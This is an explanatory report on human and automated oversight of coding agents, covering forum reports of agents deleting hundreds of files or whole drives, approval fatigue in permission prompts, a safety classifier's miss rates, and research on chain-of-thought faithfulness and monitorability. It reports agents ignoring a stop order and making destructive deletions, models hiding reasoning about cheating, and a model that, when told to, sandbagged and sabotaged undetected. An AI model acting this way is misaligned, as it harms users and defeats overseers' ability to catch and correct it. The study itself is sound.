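Three reports on the user forum for the code editor Cursor describe losses in which other evidence survived. These are the users' own accounts, so the causes they give also need checking.

In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a Mac user describes asking the agent to rename several hundred pictures. The agent wrote its command for the bash shell, but the computer ran it in another shell, zsh. Part of each new name came out empty, so every picture received the same name and replaced the one before it, leaving a single file of roughly 50 KB from about 883.

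This is the overwriting that Gupta's diagnosis described. The agent's loop ran a separate `mv` command for each picture, so it never gave the system a command with several files, which the system would have refused. One file was left at the end, as the diagnosis predicts, whereas in Gupta's case nobody could identify that last file.

*[Windows] Agent Shell* describes an agent that tried to delete one temporary folder on a D: drive. Its command named only that folder, but according to the report, a backslash before a closing quotation mark changed how Windows interpreted the line, and the deletion spread to the root of the drive. The change journal recorded about 210,201 deletions in roughly 40 seconds.

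Someone with only the transcript would have seen a single line naming the right folder. The journal shows how many files the drive lost and how quickly, which is strong evidence that the deletion went far beyond that folder, but it doesn't prove that the quotation mark was the cause. If the user is right about the cause, the case also weakens De Masi's point that people can read the same text that the computer runs, because the command passed through more than one layer of interpretation and Windows deleted more than the folder it named.

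In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a third user blames a similar quoting error for the loss of the drive. The user had to reinstall Windows and took the evidence for the report from a backup. The user found no entry for the incident in Cursor's database table for files deleted by its AI, so an auditor who relied on that table would have missed the loss.

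## Approving commands before they run: evidence from daily use

Gupta could examine his session only after the files had disappeared, and reading a transcript, even with a scanner's help, can't undo a deletion. Approval prompts, such as the one that De Masi's user answers with `y`, let people step in before a command runs. But a prompt helps only if the user notices that the command is harmful.

### Six permission modes

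Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's six permission modes. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the earlier web shop session.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | In the web shop session |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (`default` in the settings) | Reading files | Three prompts: the first test run, the edit, the second test run |
| `acceptEdits` | Reading, editing and common file commands such as `mkdir` and `mv` inside the project | Two prompts, one for each test run |
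| `plan` | Reading, plus commands that a classifier allows | A prompt for the agent's plan, before any edit |
| `auto` | Whatever the classifier allows | Normally no prompts; the classifier checks the test runs |
| `dontAsk` | Only tools that someone approved in advance | No prompts; the tests and the edit run only if they are on the list |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | No prompts and no classifier |

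Before a shell command runs, the prompt shows it to the user, who can allow it, refuse it, or allow it and tell the harness not to ask about such commands again. Where auto mode is available, the prompt also offers "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A user who only wants to approve one command can therefore end the routine prompts for the rest of the session.

Plan approval works in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, one option in the approval prompt approves the plan and starts auto mode. Shift+Tab normally switches between modes, but it approves the plan when that prompt is open.

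Users and administrators can also write rules that allow particular commands, require approval for them, or deny them in every mode. The harness enforces these rules, whereas an instruction in the user's request only influences what the model tries to do. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

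Even in `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code by default stops before running an `rm` command that it detects is aimed at a critical location, such as the whole home folder. The check applies to the command the agent sends, so it would presumably miss the same deletion inside a script such as `reset_test_data.sh`.

Manual mode was the usual starting mode until 14 August 2026, when Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in auto mode. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions on every plan, though users and administrators can choose another. Most of the usage data below predates this change.

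### How people use the prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's API. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News's summary of the findings.

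These two trends are compatible. Someone who approves each command can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but someone who lets the agent run can only interrupt it. Experienced users may be replacing step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in. The figures don't show whether these users interrupted at the right moments or how many bad actions they missed.

Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may reflect users gradually adjusting the product to their preferences. The experienced users may also differ from the newcomers in more than experience. The approval data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the company published its findings in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

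Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither post explains the difference. Both figures come from the company's own data, which outsiders can't check, and both posts argue for a product to replace the prompts.

A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If one proposed command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of them, which is more than real users accept. Anthropic agrees that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes a 97% acceptance rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. That comparison is weak because users also choose the rejection option, "No, keep planning", to ask for small changes, and a plan has many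 more parts that someone might want to adjust than a request to run `pytest` does.

The settings people choose are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. In the August data, 62% of users had at some point used `bypassPermissions` or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python` or `node`, which run Python and JavaScript programs. Such programs can delete files or send them elsewhere, so these rules allow almost anything. The acceptance rate excludes every command users had already told the harness not to ask about.

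*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information to refuse, with some reports in both groups. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Gupta's `move` command would have looked just as routine, since nothing in it showed where `..` led. Because people file reports when something has gone wrong, the counts are weak evidence of how often automatic approval causes harm.

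*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at one technology company. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which reviews this research, the developers relied on spot-checking and rules of thumb rather than full review. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring and check the result afterwards.

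### A dangerous command among routine ones

In the August post, Anthropic reports an experiment to test whether people notice a bad command. It involved 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did nothing.

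The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused a command that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both allowed the command in the remaining 110 cases.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving commands quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command would appear.

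The absolute numbers may not apply to developers working on their own machines. The testers were paid to review commands in an unfamiliar project and had none of their own files at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. A developer who knows which folder holds the only copy of the customer data might do better, or might get just as bored after fifty prompts. But the rate was only 17% near the beginning of a session, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

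### The classifier that replaces some prompts

In auto mode, the agent can read files and make edits inside the project without a check. The classifier, a second language model, checks most other actions in up to two passes. The first pass is a quick decision to block or allow, and it leans towards blocking. If the first pass would block the action, the second reasons about it before deciding.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's other messages or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the agent's messages so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something. It removed tool output because a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker. The company measured these error rates:

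| Test | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, out of 52 real cases where the agent exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass gets rid of most false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode can't simply replace careful human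 review on high-stakes systems.

The classifier misses some of the same things as a person at a prompt. It can examine a script that the agent wrote during the session, but it would apparently see only the name of a script that was already in the project. This would be true even if the agent had read the file first, because the contents would have come back as tool output. For the same reason, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

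Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so the mode may not explain the whole difference. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, not to ordinary use.

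When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user to approve commands. A user who has seen no prompts for an hour may then have to judge commands that the classifier flagged as dangerous, with little memory of what led up to them.

### The chance of stopping one command in 200

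Suppose an agent proposes 200 commands and one of them is harmful. The user stops it only if they read its approval prompt and recognise the harm. If they read 20% of prompts at random and recognise a harmful command 70% of the time when they read it, the chance of stopping it is 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%.

| Share of prompts read | Chance of recognising the harm when read | Chance of stopping the command |
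|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 20% | 70% | 14% |
| 100% | 14% | 14% |

The last two rows show the same result for different reasons. One user hardly reads the prompts, while the other reads them all but can't tell what the commands do. Anthropic's figure of 13.6% is consistent with both. Fewer prompts might help the first user, but the second needs prompts that explain a command's effects. A user may have almost no chance of recognising the harm in `./reset_test_data.sh`, however carefully they read the prompt.

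The acceptance rate hardly distinguishes these users either. A perfect reviewer would accept 199 of the 200 commands (99.5%), and someone who never read a prompt would accept all 200.

Real users choose which commands to read, so someone who skips every `ls` but stops at every `rm` could do much better than the table suggests, provided the harmful command looks dangerous. Fatigue lowers the chance of catching it. If the testers' rates applied here, with 17% for the first 50 commands and 5% for the other 150, a harmful command placed at random would have about an 8% chance of being caught. This estimate is rough because Anthropic gives no rates for the stages in between.

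The harness could instead show the user only the commands that the classifier's first pass flags. At the measured rates, the user would see about 17 prompts for harmless commands, and the harmful command would be flagged 93% of the time. A user who read every prompt and recognised the harm 70% of the time would stop it in about 65% of sessions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a related argument with a model of a reviewer who gets tired. In that model, asking about too many actions can reduce safety, and an attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

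### Experiments with reviewers

In a study of 113 people without software backgrounds, Yan compared three ways of giving an agent permission to act. Participants supervised the agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks such as messages and purchases. It took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another had a model review them, and the third set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data.

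The group with rules blocked less of the overreach than the other two groups. Based on Yan's counts, it stopped about 40% of those actions, compared with about 60% for the group that was asked to approve each action. Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions one at a time. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group.

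Per-action approval did far better here than in Anthropic's experiment, where testers refused 13.6%. The prompts in Yan's study described actions in everyday terms, participants had practised on examples, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. In a coding session, harmful commands are rare and often hard to understand. The studies differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered most, but they suggest that no single catch rate describes human approval in general.

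People can also judge an agent by reading the record of a whole task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this with Microsoft's web agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the final study, each participant judged four finished answers on the old display and four on the new one, with about five minutes for each. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display, from 73% to 77%, and the average time per answer fell from 233 to 221 seconds. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, the time fell from 271 to 230 seconds.

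We can also calculate from the published averages that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The difference in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that they wrongly rejected with the old display. So the new display saved time but didn't help this group catch more errors.

An earlier study in the series compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist took longer, and the tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Approving one command at a time could encourage the same mistake, since every step can look sensible while the result is wrong.

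In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the hidden defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but their confidence was similar in both. When they fixed a defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. If the harness records when each prompt appeared and when the user answered, an investigator could look for approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the command. A long pause would be weaker evidence that the user did read it, since they might have left the room.

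Participants in the same experiment may have stayed alert only briefly after seeing a failure. When a task with a visible failure came just before a task with a hidden defect, they fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. With one trouble-free task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and defects that came after a visible failure weren't fixed more often overall than those that came before one. But if a single good result is enough to relax people, this could happen many times in a coding session.

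### The dispute over a shorter display

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code stopped listing the names of the files it was reading. Version 2.1.20 instead printed a line such as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)", according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic's Claude Code Update Hides File Access Details, Drawing Developer Criticism*. Users could still see the names by pressing ctrl+o.

Many developers objected. According to Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, they used the names to do security checks, see whether the agent was looking in the right place, and go back over a conversation later. One Hacker News user described watching the names to interrupt the agent and give it more context before it wasted effort.

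Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the change as a way to simplify the screen so that users could focus on code changes and command output. After the complaints, Anthropic changed the existing verbose mode to show full file paths and moved other details behind the shortcut. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, suggested that people had misunderstood how the new verbose mode worked. Some users still wanted a separate setting for the file names.

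Both sides had a reasonable point. A screen full of file names can hide the one command that matters, and the studies above give little reason to think that more text alone helps people catch errors. But Claude Code normally reads project files without asking, even in Manual mode, so the names on the screen were the main way to notice during a session that the agent had opened the wrong file, or one containing passwords. If people have to press a key to see the names, they will look only when they already suspect a problem.

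A related change in February 2026 hid the model's thinking from the display. In another post, bcherny wrote that most people don't look at the thinking, and that hiding it doesn't affect how the model thinks. The change also made Claude Code respond faster, because it no longer needed summaries of the thinking, though users could turn them back on. Someone who investigates a session later can still find the collapsed file names in the local transcript, but can't recover a summary of the thinking if none was generated.

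## What written reasoning shows about why an agent acted

An agent may run `pytest -q` because it expects a particular test to fail, or to confirm a repair it considers finished. The command is the same in both cases, so to find the reason, an investigator has to read what the model wrote around it. How much that helps depends on which parts of the model's text the harness saved and how often such text includes what led to the action.

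### Four kinds of text around one command

In the invented web shop session, the agent removed `/ 2` from the discount formula in `cart.py`. If the file had also contained the comment `# trade customers get half the discount`, the edit could have come with four kinds of text.

| Text | Example | Writer | What users receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command or edit | Remove `/ 2` from `cart.py` | The model | Claude Code and Codex both save it |
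| Visible commentary | "The code halves the discount by mistake. I'll correct it." | The model, for the user | Both save it |
| Reasoning summary | "Comparing the discount formula with the failing test" | Usually a second model, from the chain of thought | Depends on the model and the settings |
| Raw chain of thought | "The comment mentions half discounts for trade customers, so the test could be wrong. But removing `/ 2` makes it pass. Do that." | The model, before its visible message | Normally neither; Codex can show it if the model supplies it |

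The chain of thought in this example shows that the agent saw the comment and changed the formula anyway. The shop's owner would want to know this, but the summary, though accurate, leaves it out. The commentary calls the halving a mistake, although the agent had seen evidence that it was deliberate.

Anthropic rarely releases the raw text of Claude models' thinking. According to its *Building with extended thinking*, as it stood in April 2026, Claude 4 models return a summary of their thinking written by a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview return no thinking text by default, though a developer can ask for the summary. Customers who need the full text have to contact Anthropic's sales team. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the `opus` and `sonnet` options in Claude Code now select Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the company's own service, and the defaults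 for these newer models may differ.

Claude Code doesn't display thinking summaries unless the user turns them on, according to *UI & Display*, an unofficial guide to its settings. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* describes a user who opened the saved session files to read the model's reasoning and found that the thinking entries contained a signature about 600 characters long but no text.

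That signature is an encrypted copy of the full thinking, and only Anthropic has the key. The harness sends it back on later turns, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic could presumably also recover the reasoning from a user's saved transcript, but its documentation describes decryption only as a way to continue a conversation. The server ignores any text that someone types into the empty thinking field, so a forged explanation would not affect the model, though it could still mislead a person reading the file.

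Codex users can choose a concise summary of the model's reasoning, a detailed one or none. Codex also has a setting that displays the raw reasoning, but it has little effect with OpenAI's hosted models, which generally don't supply that text. One way around this is to run an open model, whose files anyone can download, on the user's own machine. OpenAI documents an option that connects Codex to such a model through LM Studio or Ollama, and the user can then keep everything the model writes.

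In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that investigators need the chain of thought to explain incidents such as a successful prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or email gives the agent instructions. They point out that public incident databases usually lack chains of thought, because companies report voluntarily and the text may be sensitive. Investigators of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face did have raw chains of thought, but they had OpenAI's cooperation.

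Ezell and colleagues also divide the causes of an incident into three groups: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and the agent's own errors of understanding or judgement. Written reasoning mostly concerns the agent's own errors. In one of their examples, an agent fails to fix a bug because the harness didn't pass on all the error messages. The agent could honestly report what it knew in its reasoning and still leave out the cause, because it never saw the missing messages.

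### The hint experiment

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning states the factors that in fact produced an answer or action. It is hard to measure for a real command, since nobody knows for certain what caused it. Researchers get round this by planting a cause themselves:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and save its answer, say B.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line of metadata that gives D as the answer key.
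3. They keep the case only if the answer moves from B to D.
4. They check whether the reasoning for D acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is a conditional probability:

P(reasoning acknowledges the hint | answer moved to the hint) = answers that moved with an acknowledgement ÷ all answers that moved

If 200 of 500 answers change to the one the hint suggests, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those 200, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. The other 300 cases don't count, even if the model discussed the hint and rejected it.

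Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. These early results made it hard to treat a chain of thought as a full account of a decision, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are now old models.

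Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice its rate in the earlier experiment. Young suggests that its rate rose because the new hints were more explicit and the judging was more generous, and that the hosted model may also have changed in the meantime.

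The method of judging had a large effect even within the study. One method accepted any keyword match and passed the remaining cases to three language models. The other had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by keywords first | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose D in an earlier conversation" | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is D | 97.3% | 53.9% |
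| Metadata gives D as the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects D | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained D from the answer key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor hint. A model can write that the professor favours D, say it will check for itself, and then give an argument that concludes D. The keyword method counts this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge may not. Transcript readers have the same problem, because a passing mention of a file doesn't show that the file determined what the agent did. Young didn't compare either method with human labels, so it is unclear which method's figures are right.

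Young also found keywords related to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Under either explanation, someone who sees only an agent's visible commentary can miss a factor that is plain in its reasoning.

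### When a model has to write its steps down

A model needs almost no computation to follow a hint that simply names an answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argued that harder hints should leave more evidence in the written reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token (a word or part of a word). If following a hint takes more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can see, and build on them. Their experiments supported this, but only on Gemini models.

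Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their simple hint put a wrong answer in a metadata tag. Their complex hint gave a formula such as (X + D) mod 4, in which each letter stands for a number, starting with A as 0 and B as 1. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing that by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which points to option C. They tested each model on 60 questions that it got right at least half the time without a hint, because a model that can't answer a question has more reason to use the hint.

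The measure was how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, minus how often it chose the same wrong answer without a hint. With the simple hint, this difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With the complex hint, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, which had received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but nearly always showed the calculation.

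This supports the argument from necessity, with two reservations. The experiment can't distinguish a model that is unable to work out the hint silently from one that becomes less willing to cheat when it has to write out the calculation. The paper also doesn't state whether the reasoning it judged from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 was raw or summarised. If GPT-5.5's reasoning was summarised, the summary may have left out some mentions of the hint, making the model look more secretive than it was.

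One model may need to reason in writing to do a task that another can do without it. Dhoot and colleagues compared each model's accuracy at decoding hints with and without written reasoning. On a hint that involved multiplying large numbers, writing raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. The task is easier than it looks because it only requires the remainder after dividing the product by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number. An auditor therefore can't tell from how hard a task looks whether the agent had to work through it in writing.

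Models also tended to write out their steps when they didn't need to. For every combination of model and complex hint, the model followed the hint without acknowledging it in at most 30% of cases, including combinations where it could have worked out the hint silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from training and warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

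Tests of OLMo-3, an open model with published versions from several stages of training, show that training can change how often a model conceals its use of hints. After training on worked examples, the model followed 19% of simple hints and concealed this in 43% of those cases, after a correction for chance. It often described the conflict openly, as in "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which taught it which of two answers people or other models prefer, it followed only 15% of hints but concealed this in 57% of those cases. It often worked out a new justification for the hinted answer and presented it as its own insight. This is harder for a reader to notice than a missing explanation, because the reasoning looks complete.

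### Detecting misbehaviour from incomplete reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can reveal that it is doing something it shouldn't, even if the reasoning leaves out the cause, and an auditor may only need to know that much. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed it planning to cheat by skipping unit tests. A reader could have stopped the agent without knowing what in its training had led it to cheat.

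Monitorability is how well a reader can predict or detect a given kind of behaviour from a model's reasoning or actions. It can be fairly high even when faithfulness is low, because a long session gives the reader several chances to notice the behaviour. Suppose an agent uses a forbidden file in five steps, and its reasoning mentions the file in 25% of such steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one mention would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. But they probably aren't independent, because a model that doesn't mention the file once may not mention it at all, which would leave the chance nearer 25%.

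OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) measures detection directly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reuses its tests and describes two kinds. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the agent's input and check whether its behaviour changes. They then ask a monitor, usually another language model, to infer the change from the agent's reasoning. In an outcome-property test, they use questions whose answers have a known property and ask the monitor for evidence that the agent used that property.

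*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines Guan and colleagues' metric, g-mean², as sensitivity multiplied by specificity. Sensitivity is how often the monitor flags cases that show the behaviour, and specificity is how often it does not flag cases that lack it. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity scores 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because its specificity is 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

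The metric doesn't reflect how rare the behaviour is. If 5 sessions in 1,000 involve misconduct, the monitor that scores 0.72 would flag four or five of them, along with 199 innocent ones. The monitor could still help choose which sessions a person should read, but its flags alone would be poor grounds for accusing anyone.

Intervention tests also need to adjust for answers that would have been the same without the intervention. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the monitor's detection rate by the share of successes that the intervention caused, and caps the result at 1. For example, if a hint raises the number of correct answers from 20 in 100 to 80, it accounts for 60 of the 80, or 75%. Even a perfect monitor shouldn't attribute the other 20 to the hint, so a monitor that attributes 60% of the correct answers to it would score 0.60 ÷ 0.75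 = 0.8.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors given access to an agent's chain of thought did better than monitors given only its actions. Most Claude Code and Codex users are closer to the second case, since they have the commands, outputs and commentary but not the raw reasoning. The provider has all of these, so it is better placed than the customer to notice misconduct in the customer's session.

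The same research found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. But monitors did about equally well with DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts and refines many tokens at once, as with the ordinary Gemma model, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning in these tests.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade reasoning for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on both measures when tested on hard benchmarks. The researchers say the method measures models' default behaviour and can't replace tests with models that try to evade the reader. A false justification could also score well on both measures, because each step can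 be clear and lead to the stated answer.

Tests for evasion have become more important with OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

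OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide. It found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and considers Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Astra's reasoning in ordinary use may show less evidence of misbehaviour partly because Astra misbehaves less. But the model did misbehave in the adversarial tests, and the monitors still missed some of it. OpenAI continues to monitor chains of thought, and concludes that auditors also need methods that don't rely on them.

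According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. If the argument from necessity is right, such a model could complete harder steps without writing them down. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

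Training can also make written reasoning less reliable as evidence, even if the model's design stays the same. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which a model penalised for reasoning about cheating kept cheating but hid the reasoning. Developers who use chains of thought to catch misconduct therefore have a reason not to grade the model on them during training.

### A required reason for every command

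Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, proposes making the reason part of the command. In his prototype, an agent must submit each shell command with a type and a reason in ordinary words. The seven types are collecting information, changing state, testing a hypothesis, verifying finished work, setting up, reverting and cleaning up. The harness refuses a call if the type is missing or the reason is shorter than 20 characters. For a hypothesis test, the reason must also state the agent's belief and what result would refute it.

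The agent picks the type according to why it is running the command, so the type would distinguish the two uses of `pytest -q`. The harness saves each accepted call in a journal with its reason and exit code, and turns the journal into a readable report during the session. Tools that read or edit files need a reason but no type.

In one of Monperrus's tests, an agent had to repair a script that summarised orders. The agent wrote that there should be 4 unique customers, but the instructions called for counting customers across all orders, which gave 7, and a later check failed because of this mistake. The misunderstanding wasn't visible in the commands, but someone reading the agent's reasons could have caught it before the run ended. In Gupta's session, a reason such as "Create the new folder on the desktop" would have recorded where the agent thought it was working, and a reviewer could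 have compared that with the disk.

A reason that an agent must give with each command has some clear advantages as evidence over one it volunteers. An agent that comments only when it chooses to may say nothing before an important command. The harness also receives the required reason before it runs the command, so the agent can't adjust the reason to fit the result, as it can in a closing message. Because each reason comes with its command, an investigator doesn't have to guess which command a remark refers to.

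The harness can also check the type against the command. If an agent labels a call as collecting information but the command contains `rm` or `git commit`, the harness can block it without analyzing the task. The check would miss the deletion inside `./reset_test_data.sh`, and an agent that wanted to delete files could label the call as cleanup and give a plausible reason.

Requiring an agent to give a reason doesn't make the reason more likely to be true. Monperrus accepts that the reason is a claim about an intention, and that a model can write a convincing reason for a bad command. The requirement might produce more false reasons, since the harness makes the agent write one every time. In Young's results, final answers seldom mentioned the hint. The required reason is also written for a reader, so it could omit factors that appear in the raw chain of thought.

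The hint experiment could test this. Researchers could leave a file of expected test results in a project and assign the same repairs to two groups of agents, one that has to state reasons and one that may comment freely. They would then count how often the agents that copied from the file acknowledged it. If the rates were similar, the main benefit of the requirement would be a complete and orderly record. Monperrus's published examples, one session of 8 calls and one of 15, show that an agent can work under the rule but don't include this comparison.

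The prototype appears to keep its journal inside the project, so the journal would be as open to later editing as a local transcript.

### Evidence from inside the model

Some researchers look for reasons in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It turns the activations at one point in the model's processing into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, then or later, even if it never says them.

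A model processes text through a series of layers. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts to obtain a matrix J, so that the result would reflect the model's general tendencies and not one particular conversation. To read an activation h, they calculate:

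word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here W is the model's matrix that turns final activations into token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words describe what the activation represents.

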